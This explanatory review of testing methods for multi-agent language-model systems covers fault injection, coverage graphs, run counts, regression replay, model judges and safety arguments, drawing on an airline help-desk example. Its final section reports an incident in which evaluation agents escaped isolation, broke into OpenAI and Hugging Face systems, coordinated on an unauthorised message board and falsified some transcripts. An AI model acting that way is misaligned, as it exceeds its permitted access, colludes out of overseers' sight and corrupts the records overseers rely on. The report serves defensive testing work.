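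They then presented the same calculations as a loan application that passes from an intake officer to a risk analyst, a compliance officer and an approval manager. This version also had 150 runs.

| Fault | Success, arithmetic | Later stages corrupted | Success, loan version | Later stages corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The delegated task is ambiguous | 0.30 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
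| The context contains false information | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Sub-agents' outputs conflict | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| A stage acts too early | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

When the tool failed, the model did the calculation itself. When the task was ambiguous, it guessed the intended operation in about a third of the runs. It never recovered from the other three faults, which produced no error message.

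In the loan version, some success rates changed, but their order stayed roughly the same. Success after a tool fault fell from 30 of 30 runs to 21 of 30, which is unlikely to be chance. Successes on ambiguous tasks rose from 9 to 12. Chen and colleagues suggest that the business setting helped the model interpret these tasks, but the rise could easily be chance.

They also repeated the arithmetic version with three models:

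| Fault | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The delegated task is ambiguous | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The context contains false information | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sub-agents' outputs conflict | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| A stage acts too early | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Opus recovered from conflicting outputs in 3 of 30 runs, so "never" is too strong for that fault. Even for a fault with no recoveries in 30 runs, the upper limit of the Wilson interval for the true recovery rate is about 11%. All three models come from Anthropic, and other companies' models may behave differently.

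Some runs used automatic retries, which did not help with the three hidden faults. The false information was still in the prompt, so the model repeated the mistake and the system took longer to detect it. A retry can work when the cause has gone away, as with a brief network failure, but it won't correct a wrong flight number in shared memory.

The perfect recovery from tool faults may not carry over to other work either. A model can add two numbers without a calculator, but it can't look up a passenger's booking without the database. A test of the airline's system should require the agent to report the failure rather than invent the missing details.

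### How far an error spreads

Chen and colleagues next injected an error near the start of chains with three to seven stages, in 750 runs, and counted the later stages it corrupted. The following results are averages over the four faults other than tool failure.

| Stages in the chain | Average later stages corrupted |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 2.80 |
| 6 | 3.63 |
| 7 | 4.67 |

The task's design causes much of this growth. Each stage needs the number from the previous one, so an uncorrected error always reaches the end. For the three hidden faults, every stage after the error was corrupted, so the number of corrupted stages was the chain length minus two. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the growth only as supporting evidence.

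Only the ambiguous tasks could have shown a different pattern. In these tasks, an average of 0.7 later stages became corrupted in the shortest chain and 3.7 in the longest. An error could reach one later stage in the shortest chain and five in the longest, so the share of reachable stages that became corrupted hardly changed with length (0.70 and 0.74).

In a real workflow, an error may not spread so far. A wrong meal preference doesn't affect a seat change, and a later agent may reread the booking and replace a wrong flight number. The experiment also ran one model through a series of prompts, with no separate agents to question one another. Testers should inject an error into their own system and use the trace to find which later agents relied on it.

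### Repair with and without a trusted value

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues let a model acting as the router correct anything that looked wrong, which seemed to limit the spread of hidden faults. The system recovered from 83% of faults other than tool failure, compared with 8% under the ordinary policies. In seven-stage chains, errors corrupted an average of 0.83 later stages instead of 4.6.

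However, the router had also received the correct value from the previous stage. When the researchers repeated the test, recovery was 67% (16 of 24 cases) with this value and 8% (2 of 24) without it. The model could correct an error when it had a reliable value to compare against, but it rarely noticed an error on its own.

Developers can check shared memory for errors if the deployed system has a separate record to compare it with. An airline often has one, because its booking database holds the flight number and the current seat. Code can compare shared memory with the database before each seat change. If a fact exists only in the agents' conversation, the system has nothing to compare it with, and asking a model to look for mistakes may achieve little.

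### What a self-healing orchestrator can repair

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) reports much higher recovery rates. Its orchestrator monitors each step for signs of failure, identifies the likely cause, chooses a remedy and verifies the result. After a timeout, it waits and tries again or uses another tool. It repairs invalid arguments, looks up outdated information again and checks conflicting evidence against another source. A budget limits the number of attempts, and when it runs out, the system gives a partial answer, escalates or stops.

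The main experiment had 100 tasks and 9,000 runs with simulated tools. The self-healing orchestrator completed 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for simple retries and 93.8% for a system that made a new plan after each failure. These averages include many runs without a fault, so a fixed workflow with no recovery still completed 70.1%, even though it failed whenever a fault occurred.

The results for runs with at least one fault are more informative:

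| Fault | Retries only | New plan | Self-healing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory evidence | 85.7% | 68.6% | 100.0% |
| Outdated context | 73.1% | 64.6% | 100.0% |
| Malformed output | 68.8% | 71.1% | 98.2% |
| Partial response | 59.0% | 61.1% | 89.7% |
| Changed data format | 62.7% | 62.8% | 89.6% |
| Timeout | 62.9% | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| Unavailable tool | 64.4% | 44.0% | 75.3% |

Choosing the right remedy mattered most when the system had few attempts. With one attempt, self-healing completed 94.0% of runs and retries completed 85.3%. With five attempts, they completed 100% and 99.2%. In a separate test, removing the part that identifies the cause of a failure reduced success from 99.3% to 95.7%.

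Two of these faults resemble ones that the models in OrchestraBench failed to handle. Contradictory evidence is similar to conflicting outputs, and outdated context is a kind of false information. But Babu and Agrawal injected faults that the system could detect, usually through an explicit error signal. Chen and colleagues' model received no such signal and had to detect the problem on its own.

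Babu and Agrawal tested hidden faults separately, with tools that returned plausible but wrong answers. Without a verifier, the self-healing orchestrator passed on a wrong answer in 17.6% of its completed outputs, slightly more often than simple retries did (14.6%). With a verifier, it passed on no wrong answers, but the verifier used the tasks' own success criteria. As in OrchestraBench, recovery from hidden errors depended on information that a deployed system may not have.

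The main experiment also simulated the model's behaviour. In a smaller test with a live model, self-healing, retries and new plans each completed all 30 runs, so the test couldn't show which was best. In another small test, self-healing succeeded in 29 of 30 runs without the verifier and in all 30 with it.

### Faults during payments and other side effects

Babu and Agrawal's simulated tools only looked things up, checked evidence or made calculations, so calling one twice did no harm. But if the airline's refund tool pays $90 and the confirmation is lost, an orchestrator that retries may pay another $90. It would then have detected the fault and acted on it within the time windows, but broken the contract that allows one refund per claim.

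Babu and Agrawal recommend stricter recovery rules for such tools, including idempotency checks, which ensure that repeating a request has no further effect. The airline can give each refund a unique number and have the payment service ignore a second request with the same number. A new plan must keep that number, or the service will treat the repeated refund as a new one.

To test this, the airline should inject a timeout just before the payment in one run and just after it in another. In the first run, the system should send the refund on its second attempt, and in the second run it should send nothing more after the timeout. The payment records for each run should show exactly one refund of $90. If the tester injects only the earlier timeout, a system that pays twice after a lost confirmation will pass the test.

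## Test adequacy: which paths were exercised and how many runs are enough

A test suite can miss a fault because it never creates the situation that triggers the fault, as when a tester injects a timeout before a payment but never after it. It can also miss a fault that appears in only one run in fifty because it creates the triggering situation only once. Testers therefore need to know which parts of the system their tests reached and how many times they ran each test. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted standard for when a set of agent tests is adequate, so each project relies on its own rules, such as an acceptable number of failures.

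### Thirteen obligations in the airline help desk

Structural coverage is the share of a system's declared agents, permissions, prohibitions and handoffs that tests have exercised. Kahani and Bagherzadeh calculate it from a graph:

$$G = (V_A,\ V_T,\ E_{\text{allow}},\ E_{\text{restrict}},\ E_{\text{del}}).$$

$V_A$ is the set of agents and $V_T$ the set of tools. The other three sets contain the links between them, which are permitted tool uses, prohibited tool uses and handoffs. Each link creates one obligation, meaning one thing that the tests must exercise, and so does each agent that a request can reach. Tools don't add obligations of their own. The airline help desk has 13 obligations:

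| Type | Obligations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | triage; FAQ; seat booking | 3 |
| Permitted tool uses | FAQ agent uses the lookup tool; seat-booking agent uses the seat-update tool | 2 |
| Prohibited tool uses | triage uses either tool; FAQ agent uses the seat-update tool; seat-booking agent uses the lookup tool | 4 |
| Handoffs | triage to FAQ and back; triage to seat booking and back | 4 |

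Suppose a suite has two tests, a question about baggage and a request for seat 7A. Together they exercise all three agents, both permitted tool uses and two handoffs, which is seven of the 13 obligations, or 54%. The system completes both tasks, but the tests never exercise a handoff back to triage or any of the prohibitions.

Full coverage requires a suite to exercise each handoff once, but not in any particular sequence. In the airline's demonstration code, a second handoff to seat booking in the same conversation replaces the flight number. A suite could meet all 13 obligations without making that second handoff, so the tester has to add important sequences separately.

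The graph also contains only what the specification declares. If the specification neither permits nor prohibits a tool for an agent, Kahani and Bagherzadeh treat that agent-tool pair as unspecified, and it creates no obligation. Forgetting to declare a prohibition therefore doesn't lower the score.

### Why a missing call does not test a prohibition

When the FAQ agent answers the baggage question, the trace contains no forbidden seat update. This is weak evidence that the prohibition works, because nothing in the question gave the agent a reason to change a seat. Kahani and Bagherzadeh count a prohibition as tested only if the trace contains explicit evidence, such as a recorded attempt, a refusal or a rejection by the surrounding program.

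To produce this evidence, a language model writes a message designed to get an agent to call the forbidden tool, without naming the tool. For the FAQ agent, the message might be, "You said row 5 has more legroom, so put me in 5A." The experiment used stand-in tools (stubs) that recorded any forbidden call and returned a refusal.

The experiment counts only attempted calls, so its measure is narrower than the definition. If the FAQ agent attempts no call, the model may have stayed within its limits, or the message may have been too weak to prompt one. In either case, the run hasn't tested the code that should block the call, so that code still needs its own test with a mock agent.

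### Results from ten workflows

Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied the method to the airline help desk and nine other workflows built with the OpenAI Agents SDK. The same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the test messages and ran the agents. It had up to five attempts at each obligation, and they ran each evaluation once.

| Type | Obligations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 49 | not in the main results |
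| Permitted tool uses | 65 | 45 exercised (69.2%) |
| Prohibited tool uses | 248 | 23 attempted (9.3%) |
| Handoffs | 41 | 31 exercised (75.6%) |
| Total | 403 | |

The figures in the table above come from the paper's results section, where the rows for the ten workflows add up to them. The abstract and introduction give different figures, 54 of 75 permitted uses and 36 of 48 handoffs. These would bring the total to 420 obligations, although the abstract also gives the total as 403. The percentages are close either way, so the discrepancy hardly affects the conclusions.

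The workflows attempted 9.3% of prohibited uses overall, but the rate varied widely among them. One workflow accounts for 132 of the 248 prohibitions and only six of the violations. The other nine violated 17 of 116, or 14.7%. Four workflows had no violations, while a social-media system attempted two of its three prohibited uses.

The airline system scored zero out of four, but its trace contains a forbidden call. One message was meant to get the seat-booking agent to use the lookup tool. The triage agent tried to use it instead, which is also forbidden. The program didn't count this attempt because the message targeted the seat-booking agent, and the message targeting triage produced no attempt. A tester can avoid this problem by checking every trace against every prohibition.

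An obligation can go unexercised even when the system has no fault. Most of the unexercised obligations involved agents two handoffs away or specialists with overlapping jobs, which are hard to reach with a single message. In one workflow, many of the "permitted tools" were handoffs that the test program couldn't call as tools.

A system can also be unreliable at meeting an obligation that the tests have exercised. In one workflow, the test needed an assistant to hand the user to a Spanish-speaking agent. The assistant answered the first three messages itself and made the handoff only after the fourth, which asked it to reply in Spanish or connect the user with someone who could. The handoff counts as fully covered if one of up to five attempts succeeds. Even if each attempt had only a 30% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 83% of the time.

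The evaluation took almost 11 hours and 3,637 model calls. At the same speed, ten repetitions would take four and a half days, so a developer has to decide which obligations most need repeated runs.

### Coverage of the orchestrator's code

The graph describes agents and tools, but ordinary code has to read the model's output, switch agents and handle errors. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how well developers test this code in ten widely used open-source systems, five of them multi-agent. In the code that depends on a model's output, the existing tests ran an average of 44% of the lines and 41% of the branches (the alternative paths that follow a decision in the code).

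Xiong and colleagues then examined 700 of these decisions individually. Orchestration decisions had the worst coverage. Tests exercised every outcome for 14 of the 98 and no outcome for 62. Tests exercised every outcome for 63 of the 165 tool-call decisions. They suggest that tool calls are easier to test because their format is fixed, whereas an orchestration decision may depend on everything that happened earlier in the run.

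A test can run a line of code without detecting a mistake in it. The researchers measured this with mutation testing, which makes small deliberate changes to a program and counts how many cause a test to fail. If changing "more than $100" to "less than $100" in the refund code causes no test to fail, the tests don't check the limit. On average, the existing tests caught 33.6% of the deliberate changes. About a quarter of the changes went undetected even though the tests ran the changed code.

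The coding agent Kimi Code did best, with 71%. Its developers had written reusable tools that imitate model replies, tool results and servers, so a new test could easily recreate a realistic situation. Xiong and colleagues built a test generator around the same idea and found 122 bugs in the ten systems, including 88 previously unknown ones. Developers had confirmed 69 of them when the paper was submitted.

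### How much clean runs can rule out

Once a test reaches the right part of the system, the tester has to decide how often to repeat it. If a system fails with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the probability of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

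The approximation is called the rule of three. RouteBR made no false dispatches in 166 cases. If the cases were drawn independently from real requests, the upper bound on its false dispatch rate would be about 1.8%. The Wilson interval used earlier gives 2.3%, mainly because it allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side instead of 5% on one side.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean runs needed |
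|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

How many runs are enough depends on how often the situation arises and how much harm a failure would do. Suppose strangers try to change other passengers' bookings 2,000 times a year. At a failure rate of 1.8%, 36 of those attempts would succeed, compared with two at a rate of 0.1%.

The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests 10 to 20 runs for tests of safety constraints and the order of steps, and 50 to 100 for tests against attacks. Twenty clean runs leave an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate, and 100 leave 3%. These run counts are reasonable for catching common faults during development, but they can't show that a fault is rare. The handbook also describes a test that passes 85% to 95% of the time as "flaky but acceptable". That may be fine for a test of whether an agent finds the best answer,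 but it would let an agent break a contract against paying strangers in up to 15% of runs.

These calculations require a fixed plan. If one of the runs fails, the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total, with no other failures, to get an upper bound of 0.1%. If the developer fixes the fault, the count starts again, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

The tester also shouldn't check the results after every run and stop as soon as they look good. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) reports 200 simulations that recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after each of up to 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the simulations. Intervals from a method designed for repeated checks did so in 99.5%, but they were wider.

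### Succeeding every time

A task can be unreliable even when each of its steps usually succeeds. If a request needs five handoffs and each independently succeeds 98% of the time, all five succeed with probability $0.98^5$, or about 90%.

Dependence between handoffs can only make a modest difference in this example. The chance that at least one of the five fails is at most five times 2%, so all five succeed in at least 90% of runs. The most they can succeed together is 98%, if all the failures fall in the same runs. But each handoff's 98% success rate has to be measured in the full task, because a handoff that works 98% of the time on its own may fail more often after an earlier agent has left out the confirmation number.

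Repeated requests raise a similar problem. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes two measures for an agent that attempts the same task $k$ times:

- **pass@k** is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed.

If an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight attempts, but the probability that it succeeds all eight times is $0.9^8$, or about 43%. The chance of at least one success is the right measure for a programmer who can try several pieces of code and keep the one that works. An airline needs to know how likely the agent is to succeed every time, because correct bookings for seven passengers don't help an eighth whose booking went wrong.

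*ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that raising the single-run success rate to the power $k$ gives pass^k only if the attempts are independent. Suppose an agent always succeeds on nine of ten tasks and always fails on the tenth. Its average success rate and average pass^8 are both 90%. An agent that has a 90% chance of success on every task has the same average success rate but a pass^8 of only 43%. The first agent has one fault that a developer can find and fix, while the second can fail on any task. Testers can tell the two apart only by running each task several times and recording the results for each task separately.

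*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) illustrates this with agents that diagnose the causes of software failures. The researchers ran two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, three times on each case. The share of cases solved at least once was only two to seven percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. Sol's main advantage was reliability, which would not be visible if only the best attempt were reported.

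A single run could also have reversed a comparison between methods. With Luna, one agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% in its three runs, while another ranged from 66% to 71%.

Current models also fail to repeat their successes on some hard tasks. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents have to rebuild electronic circuits after experimenting with their inputs and outputs. GPT-6 Astra passed both of its two attempts on five of the 18 tasks (27.8%), or on seven (38.9%) with guidance about the circuit's function. Claude Opus 5.5 passed both attempts on six tasks (33.3%) with or without guidance. These differences are too small to show which model is more reliable.

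### When runs are not independent

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, but test messages are often variations on the same situation. Suppose a tester thinks of 20 situations and has a model rephrase each one eight or nine times to make 166 messages. If the system treats all versions of a situation alike, the tester has only 20 independent cases. If no run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 14%, not 1.8%.

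Ignoring such groups can also create false differences between systems. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks, ten from each of 40 software repositories. They found a difference in 18.8% of the simulations when they treated the tasks as independent, but in only 3.5% when they allowed for similarities within each repository.

Repeating one message many times shows only how the system handles that message. If the system is deterministic, the second run adds no information, as with the VReAct agent whose ten runs amounted to five distinct ones. A tester who can do 3,000 runs should therefore usually spread them over many independently chosen requests. Repeated runs are still useful for a few high-risk requests, because they can reveal a rare routing error.

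Test results also go out of date. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual check in which a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect the provider changed something without notice, but ordinary variation could also explain a single failure. Either way, testers should spread runs over several days and repeat some after release.

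A failure rate below 0.1% on ordinary requests does not limit how often an attacker can succeed, because attackers choose their messages and can reuse any wording that works. Testing against attacks requires people or programs that actively search for such wordings, and the number of failed attacks describes only that search.

### Testing a changed system

Regression testing checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. For a multi-agent system, the change may be in the code, a prompt, a tool or the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined a coding agent with more than 300 automated tests and found that several releases still made the agent worse or less efficient. The tests checked whether the software functioned, but none measured how well the agent completed representative tasks or how many tokens it used.

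If the change is in the code, a tester can avoid most of the variation by replaying a recorded run. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision an agent makes. The tester chooses which of these points to run with new code, and the program supplies the recorded outputs for the rest. Chawla and Koul call this cut-point replay.

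In one recorded incident, a customer wants to sell about $1,000 of shares, but the agent misreads the amount and sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The developer adds a limit to the trading tool. To test the limit, the program replays the model's mistaken request and runs the new version of the tool. The test passes if the tool blocks the trade. A rerun with a live model might not repeat the mistake, which would leave the limit untested.

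Chawla and Koul tried this on six incidents. In each one, the test failed the original code and passed both the corrected code and a harmless edit. They also made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, with these results:

| Result | Number of changes |
|---|---|
| Test caught the change | 51 |
| Change made no difference for the recorded input | 110 |
| Change affected only output that the test ignored, such as a status label | 31 |

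The test caught 51 (62%) of the 82 changes that affected the tool's behaviour on the recorded input. None of the changes it missed let the original unsafe action through. A comparison test that replayed every output, including the tool's, caught none because it never ran the tool's code.

The 110 changes that made no difference show the main weakness of this method. Each recording contains one input, so the trading test might still pass if somebody raised the limit from $10,000 to $100,000, because the system would block a $190,000 trade either way. Adding trades just below and just above the $10,000 limit would catch this change.

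The incidents also had only three steps each, with no loops, retries or routing between agents, and the model calls were simulated. During a replay, the program checks how often each recorded point occurs but not the order of differently named points. It could miss a change that puts an approval after a payment, so a separate contract has to check the order.

Recorded outputs can't show how a model will behave with a new prompt or how a new model will behave, so the developer has to run the old and new versions repeatedly. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to the usual pass and fail. Suppose the seat-booking agent must succeed at least 90% of the time, and it succeeds in 18 of 20 runs. The observed rate is exactly 90%, but the 95% Wilson interval is 70% to 97%, so the right verdict is inconclusive and the tester needs more runs.

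Bhardwaj calculates that a tester needs about 100 runs per scenario to detect a ten-point drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. That number is about right for a drop from 90% to 80% if the old version's rate is already known. If the tester has to measure both versions, each needs about 215 runs. Testing 50 scenarios 100 times each takes 5,000 runs, which Bhardwaj estimates would cost $25,000 to $75,000 with an expensive model.

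A sequential test can reduce the number of runs needed by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough in either direction, according to a rule fixed in advance. Bhardwaj reports in the abstract that this cut the number of runs by 78% in all three scenarios tested, but mentions a reduction of about 50% in the introduction. The reduction depends on the size of the change, since a large drop becomes obvious after a few runs, while a small one takes more.

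Testers should also compare the two versions request by request. If a new prompt improves ten seat requests and breaks ten refund requests, the average stays the same. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* uses paired statistical tests to detect such changes on individual tasks. Testers can also compare tool sequences with little effort, and variation is a warning sign because *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* found more errors where those sequences varied.

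### Model judges that miss failures

All these calculations assume that the tester knows which runs failed. When code can't decide this, as with the request for a seat "somewhere quieter", testers often use a language model as a judge. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that model judges misclassified 9% to 24% of runs by agents that operate mobile phones.

Raw agreement with human reviewers can make a judge look better than it is. If 95% of runs are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the reviewers 95% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is zero. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of 21 judge models and 541,000 judgments, found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance. Some judges also gave very consistent verdicts but strongly favoured answers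 in a particular position, so repeating a judgment doesn't reveal this kind of error.

A model judge can also detect a failure without triggering any action. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's food-ordering agent, which has a model judge and an automatic check that can block a release. In one batch, people found nine recurring problems, and the check caught two of them. In another, people confirmed 23 defects, and the check caught none of them. By the rule of three, the check's true detection rate for such defects could be as high as 13%.

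The judge's written notes explain part of this. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations and described 114 of these as shopping cart or order confirmation problems. It could score only intent, personalisation and the brand's tone of voice, so it filed 113 of the 114 under tone of voice. The release check never used these scores, because its developers had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed rules. Some of the notes may have been false alarms, but even a correct one would not have changed the check's result.

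A tester can detect this wiring fault by submitting a run with a known defect, such as an order the customer never confirmed, and checking whether the run blocks the release.

### What a judge's score can support

Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, ask what a judge's verdict can contribute to an argument that a system is safe. They built an illustrative multi-agent system for assessing patients before surgery. One agent plays an anaesthetist and lists the patient's risks. Specialist agents, such as a cardiologist, write their own lists from the same records. A model judge then compares the lists and gives a score out of 100:

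| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share of the specialist's risks that the anaesthetist also lists | 30% |
| Critical items, defined by fixed clinical rules | 30% |
| Correct and specific statements | 20% |
| Same order of priority | 10% |
| Same recommended actions | 10% |

Their main example is bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave a patient's lungs vulnerable to high oxygen levels, even years later. Anaesthetists routinely give extra oxygen, so overlooking the drug could kill the patient. Suppose the specialist lists ten risks, including bleomycin, and the anaesthetist agent lists all of them except bleomycin. If no critical rule covers the drug and everything else matches, the score falls by only three points, to 97, and would still be classed as high agreement.

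A critical rule for bleomycin would help, because the system caps the total at 69 and asks for human review when the anaesthetist agent misses a major critical item that the specialist found. But if both agents overlook the drug, their lists match and nothing triggers the cap. Clegg and colleagues note that somebody must still check the output against the original records to find such an omission. Code that searches the records for bleomycin and its alternative names would be more reliable for this risk.

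Other parts of the score are hard to verify. The judge's instructions require it to "penalise" inaccurate statements but don't specify by how much. The judge may also report a percentage as calculated when it has only generated a plausible number. Clegg and colleagues recommend defining each measure precisely, linking every verdict to the evidence for it and doing the arithmetic in ordinary code. They also suggest human review when several judgments disagree, though this wouldn't catch an omission that all the judgments share. They report no error rates, so their work doesn't show how common these weaknesses are.

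### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a tester knows how often the judge is wrong, the tester can correct the pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating two numbers from a sample that people have also labelled. Sensitivity, $s$, is the share of good runs that the judge passes, and specificity, $t$, is the share of bad runs that it rejects. If the judge passes a share $\hat p$ of all runs, the corrected rate is

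$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + t - 1}{s + t - 1}.$$

Suppose the judge passes 95% of good runs and rejects 80% of bad ones, and it passes 87.5% of the runs in a test. The corrected pass rate is $0.675/0.75$, or 90%. Its confidence interval should include the uncertainty in the judge's 95% and 80% rates as well as in the test itself.

The same judge weakens a claim based on clean runs. If it catches 80% of failures and flags none of 3,000 runs, the upper bound on the true failure rate is about 0.125% instead of 0.1%. In practice, it would probably flag about 150 good runs by mistake, and people would have to read all the flagged runs to find any real failures.

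The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every system, but long or unusual runs may be harder to judge. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges passed 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. They did not repeat that analysis, and length may not be the only cause. In their own partly simulated test with four agents, applying the same correction to every agent gave errors of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the four correctly in 250 attempts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against sharing a correction between models without a specific justification.

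Ameur and colleagues recommend that people check a random sample of the runs. The estimate starts with a prediction for every run and corrects it with the human verdicts:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m_i + \frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat m_i)\right].$$

Here $\hat m_i$ is the predicted result of run $i$, and $Y_i$ is the human verdict (1 for success, 0 for failure). $R_i$ is 1 if a person checked the run and 0 otherwise, and $\varphi_i$ is the probability that the run is chosen for a check.

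Suppose the judge passes 950 of 1,000 runs, and the tester uses its verdicts as the predictions. Each run has a 10% chance of being checked by a person. Among the checked runs, people reject six that the judge passed and accept one that it rejected, a net difference of five. Dividing by the 10% chance of a check gives 50, so the estimated number of good runs falls from 950 to 900. With only seven disagreements, the new estimate of 90% could still be wrong by several percentage points.

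In the simulations, checking 12% of the runs kept the average error at about two percentage points, even when the predictions were poor. The method works only if the tester chooses the runs at random. A tester who checks only the runs that the judge flagged will miss the failures that it passed.

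## From passed tests to a claim that the system is safe

Suppose the airline's help desk has kept every contract in 3,000 test runs, including runs with forbidden requests and injected faults. The airline now wants to conclude that the system is safe enough for real passengers. That conclusion needs four premises besides the test results:

1. The system can do harm only through actions that it can observe and record.
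2. Every such action passes a check.
3. The rules behind the checks cover the hazards.
4. The tests represent real use.

If these are true, the airline can claim that the system is acceptably safe, meaning that the remaining risk is small enough to defend.

Each premise matters because harm can happen in four ways. It may not come through a recorded action at all (with probability $u$ per request). A recorded action may bypass the checks ($b$). A checked action may do harm that no rule forbids ($g$). Or a check may let a forbidden action through ($e$). The total probability of harm, $h$, then satisfies

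$$h \le u + b + g + e.$$

Test runs without failures bound only $e$, and only under the test conditions. If 3,000 independent runs all pass, the upper bound on $e$ is about 0.1%. But if bad advice harms one passenger in 200, $h$ is at least 0.5%, however well the system meets its contracts.

### False advice from a correct run

A passenger asks whether she can pack spare lithium batteries in her checked suitcase. Triage hands her to the FAQ agent, which calls its lookup tool and wrongly tells her that she can. Spare lithium batteries must stay out of checked baggage because they can catch fire in the hold. The right agent used the right tool, the run ended with a reply, and no database changed. The wrong answer becomes dangerous when she packs the batteries, which the system can't observe.

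One answer to this objection is to treat the reply as an action and write contracts for it. The trace framework already links each claim in a reply to the tool result that supports it, so a program could reject any claim without a link. This would catch a rule that the agent invented, but not an outdated rule in the airline's stored answers or a correct rule stated without an important exception.

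Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, describe a similar difficulty with systems that look up documents before answering. The lookup may return the wrong documents, or the model may misread the right ones. Testers should check each stage separately and also check the final reply, because an agent that combines several correct results can still add an unsupported claim.

Tests of orchestration therefore can't replace these tests of the output:

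| Test | Example of a fault it can find |
|---|---|
| Compare the reply with the stored information | The agent invents a baggage rule |
| Ask an expert to review the reply and the stored information | The stored rule is out of date, or the reply omits a warning |
| Compare the reply with the final state | The agent says that a seat has changed when it has not |
| Match prescribed passages exactly | The agent alters a legal notice |
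| Search the reply for personal data | The reply contains another passenger's phone number |
| Have people try to provoke harmful answers (red-teaming) | The agent gives dangerous advice after an unusual question |

An average score can hide a serious error, as with the missed chemotherapy drug in the surgery example. Badagi and colleagues therefore recommend a mandatory gate that fails any reply containing a factual error, whatever its other scores.

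Failing to act can also cause harm, as when nobody alerts a clinician about a patient's chest pain. Testers need contracts that require some actions as well as forbid others.

### The Hugging Face incident and undeclared links

A check can stop an action only if the action goes through it. In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity evaluations in which it meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around these restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

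Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents had done. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both of which study the risks of advanced AI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, which the agents had set up in an internal service that OpenAI provided for a different purpose. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Together, the agents reached some goals that similar agents probably could not have reached alone.

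Structural coverage would not have revealed this channel. A specification for isolated agents declares no handoffs, so the coverage graph contains no links between the agents. A test suite could exercise every declared permission without using the message board.

A separate prohibition for each sender and receiver would require more than 1.4 million prohibitions for 1,200 agents, so a more practical method is to look for places where one agent can leave information that another can read. In the airline's system, these might include the shared passenger record, notes on a booking and error logs. The tester can put a harmless marker in each place and see which agents receive it. This method finds only channels that run through places the tester has thought of.

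Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, suggest deciding where to look by assessing risk from the actions an agent could plausibly reach if a control failed, rather than from those the workflow permits. The agent could reach these actions through its tools, passwords and network connections. By that standard, two agents without a messaging tool are not isolated if they can both write to the same service.

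The incident also weakens the assumption that the system records every harmful action. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale. A contract checker that reads a false record may pass a run that broke a rule. For important actions, the tester should compare the trace with a record that the agents can't alter, such as the payment service's log.

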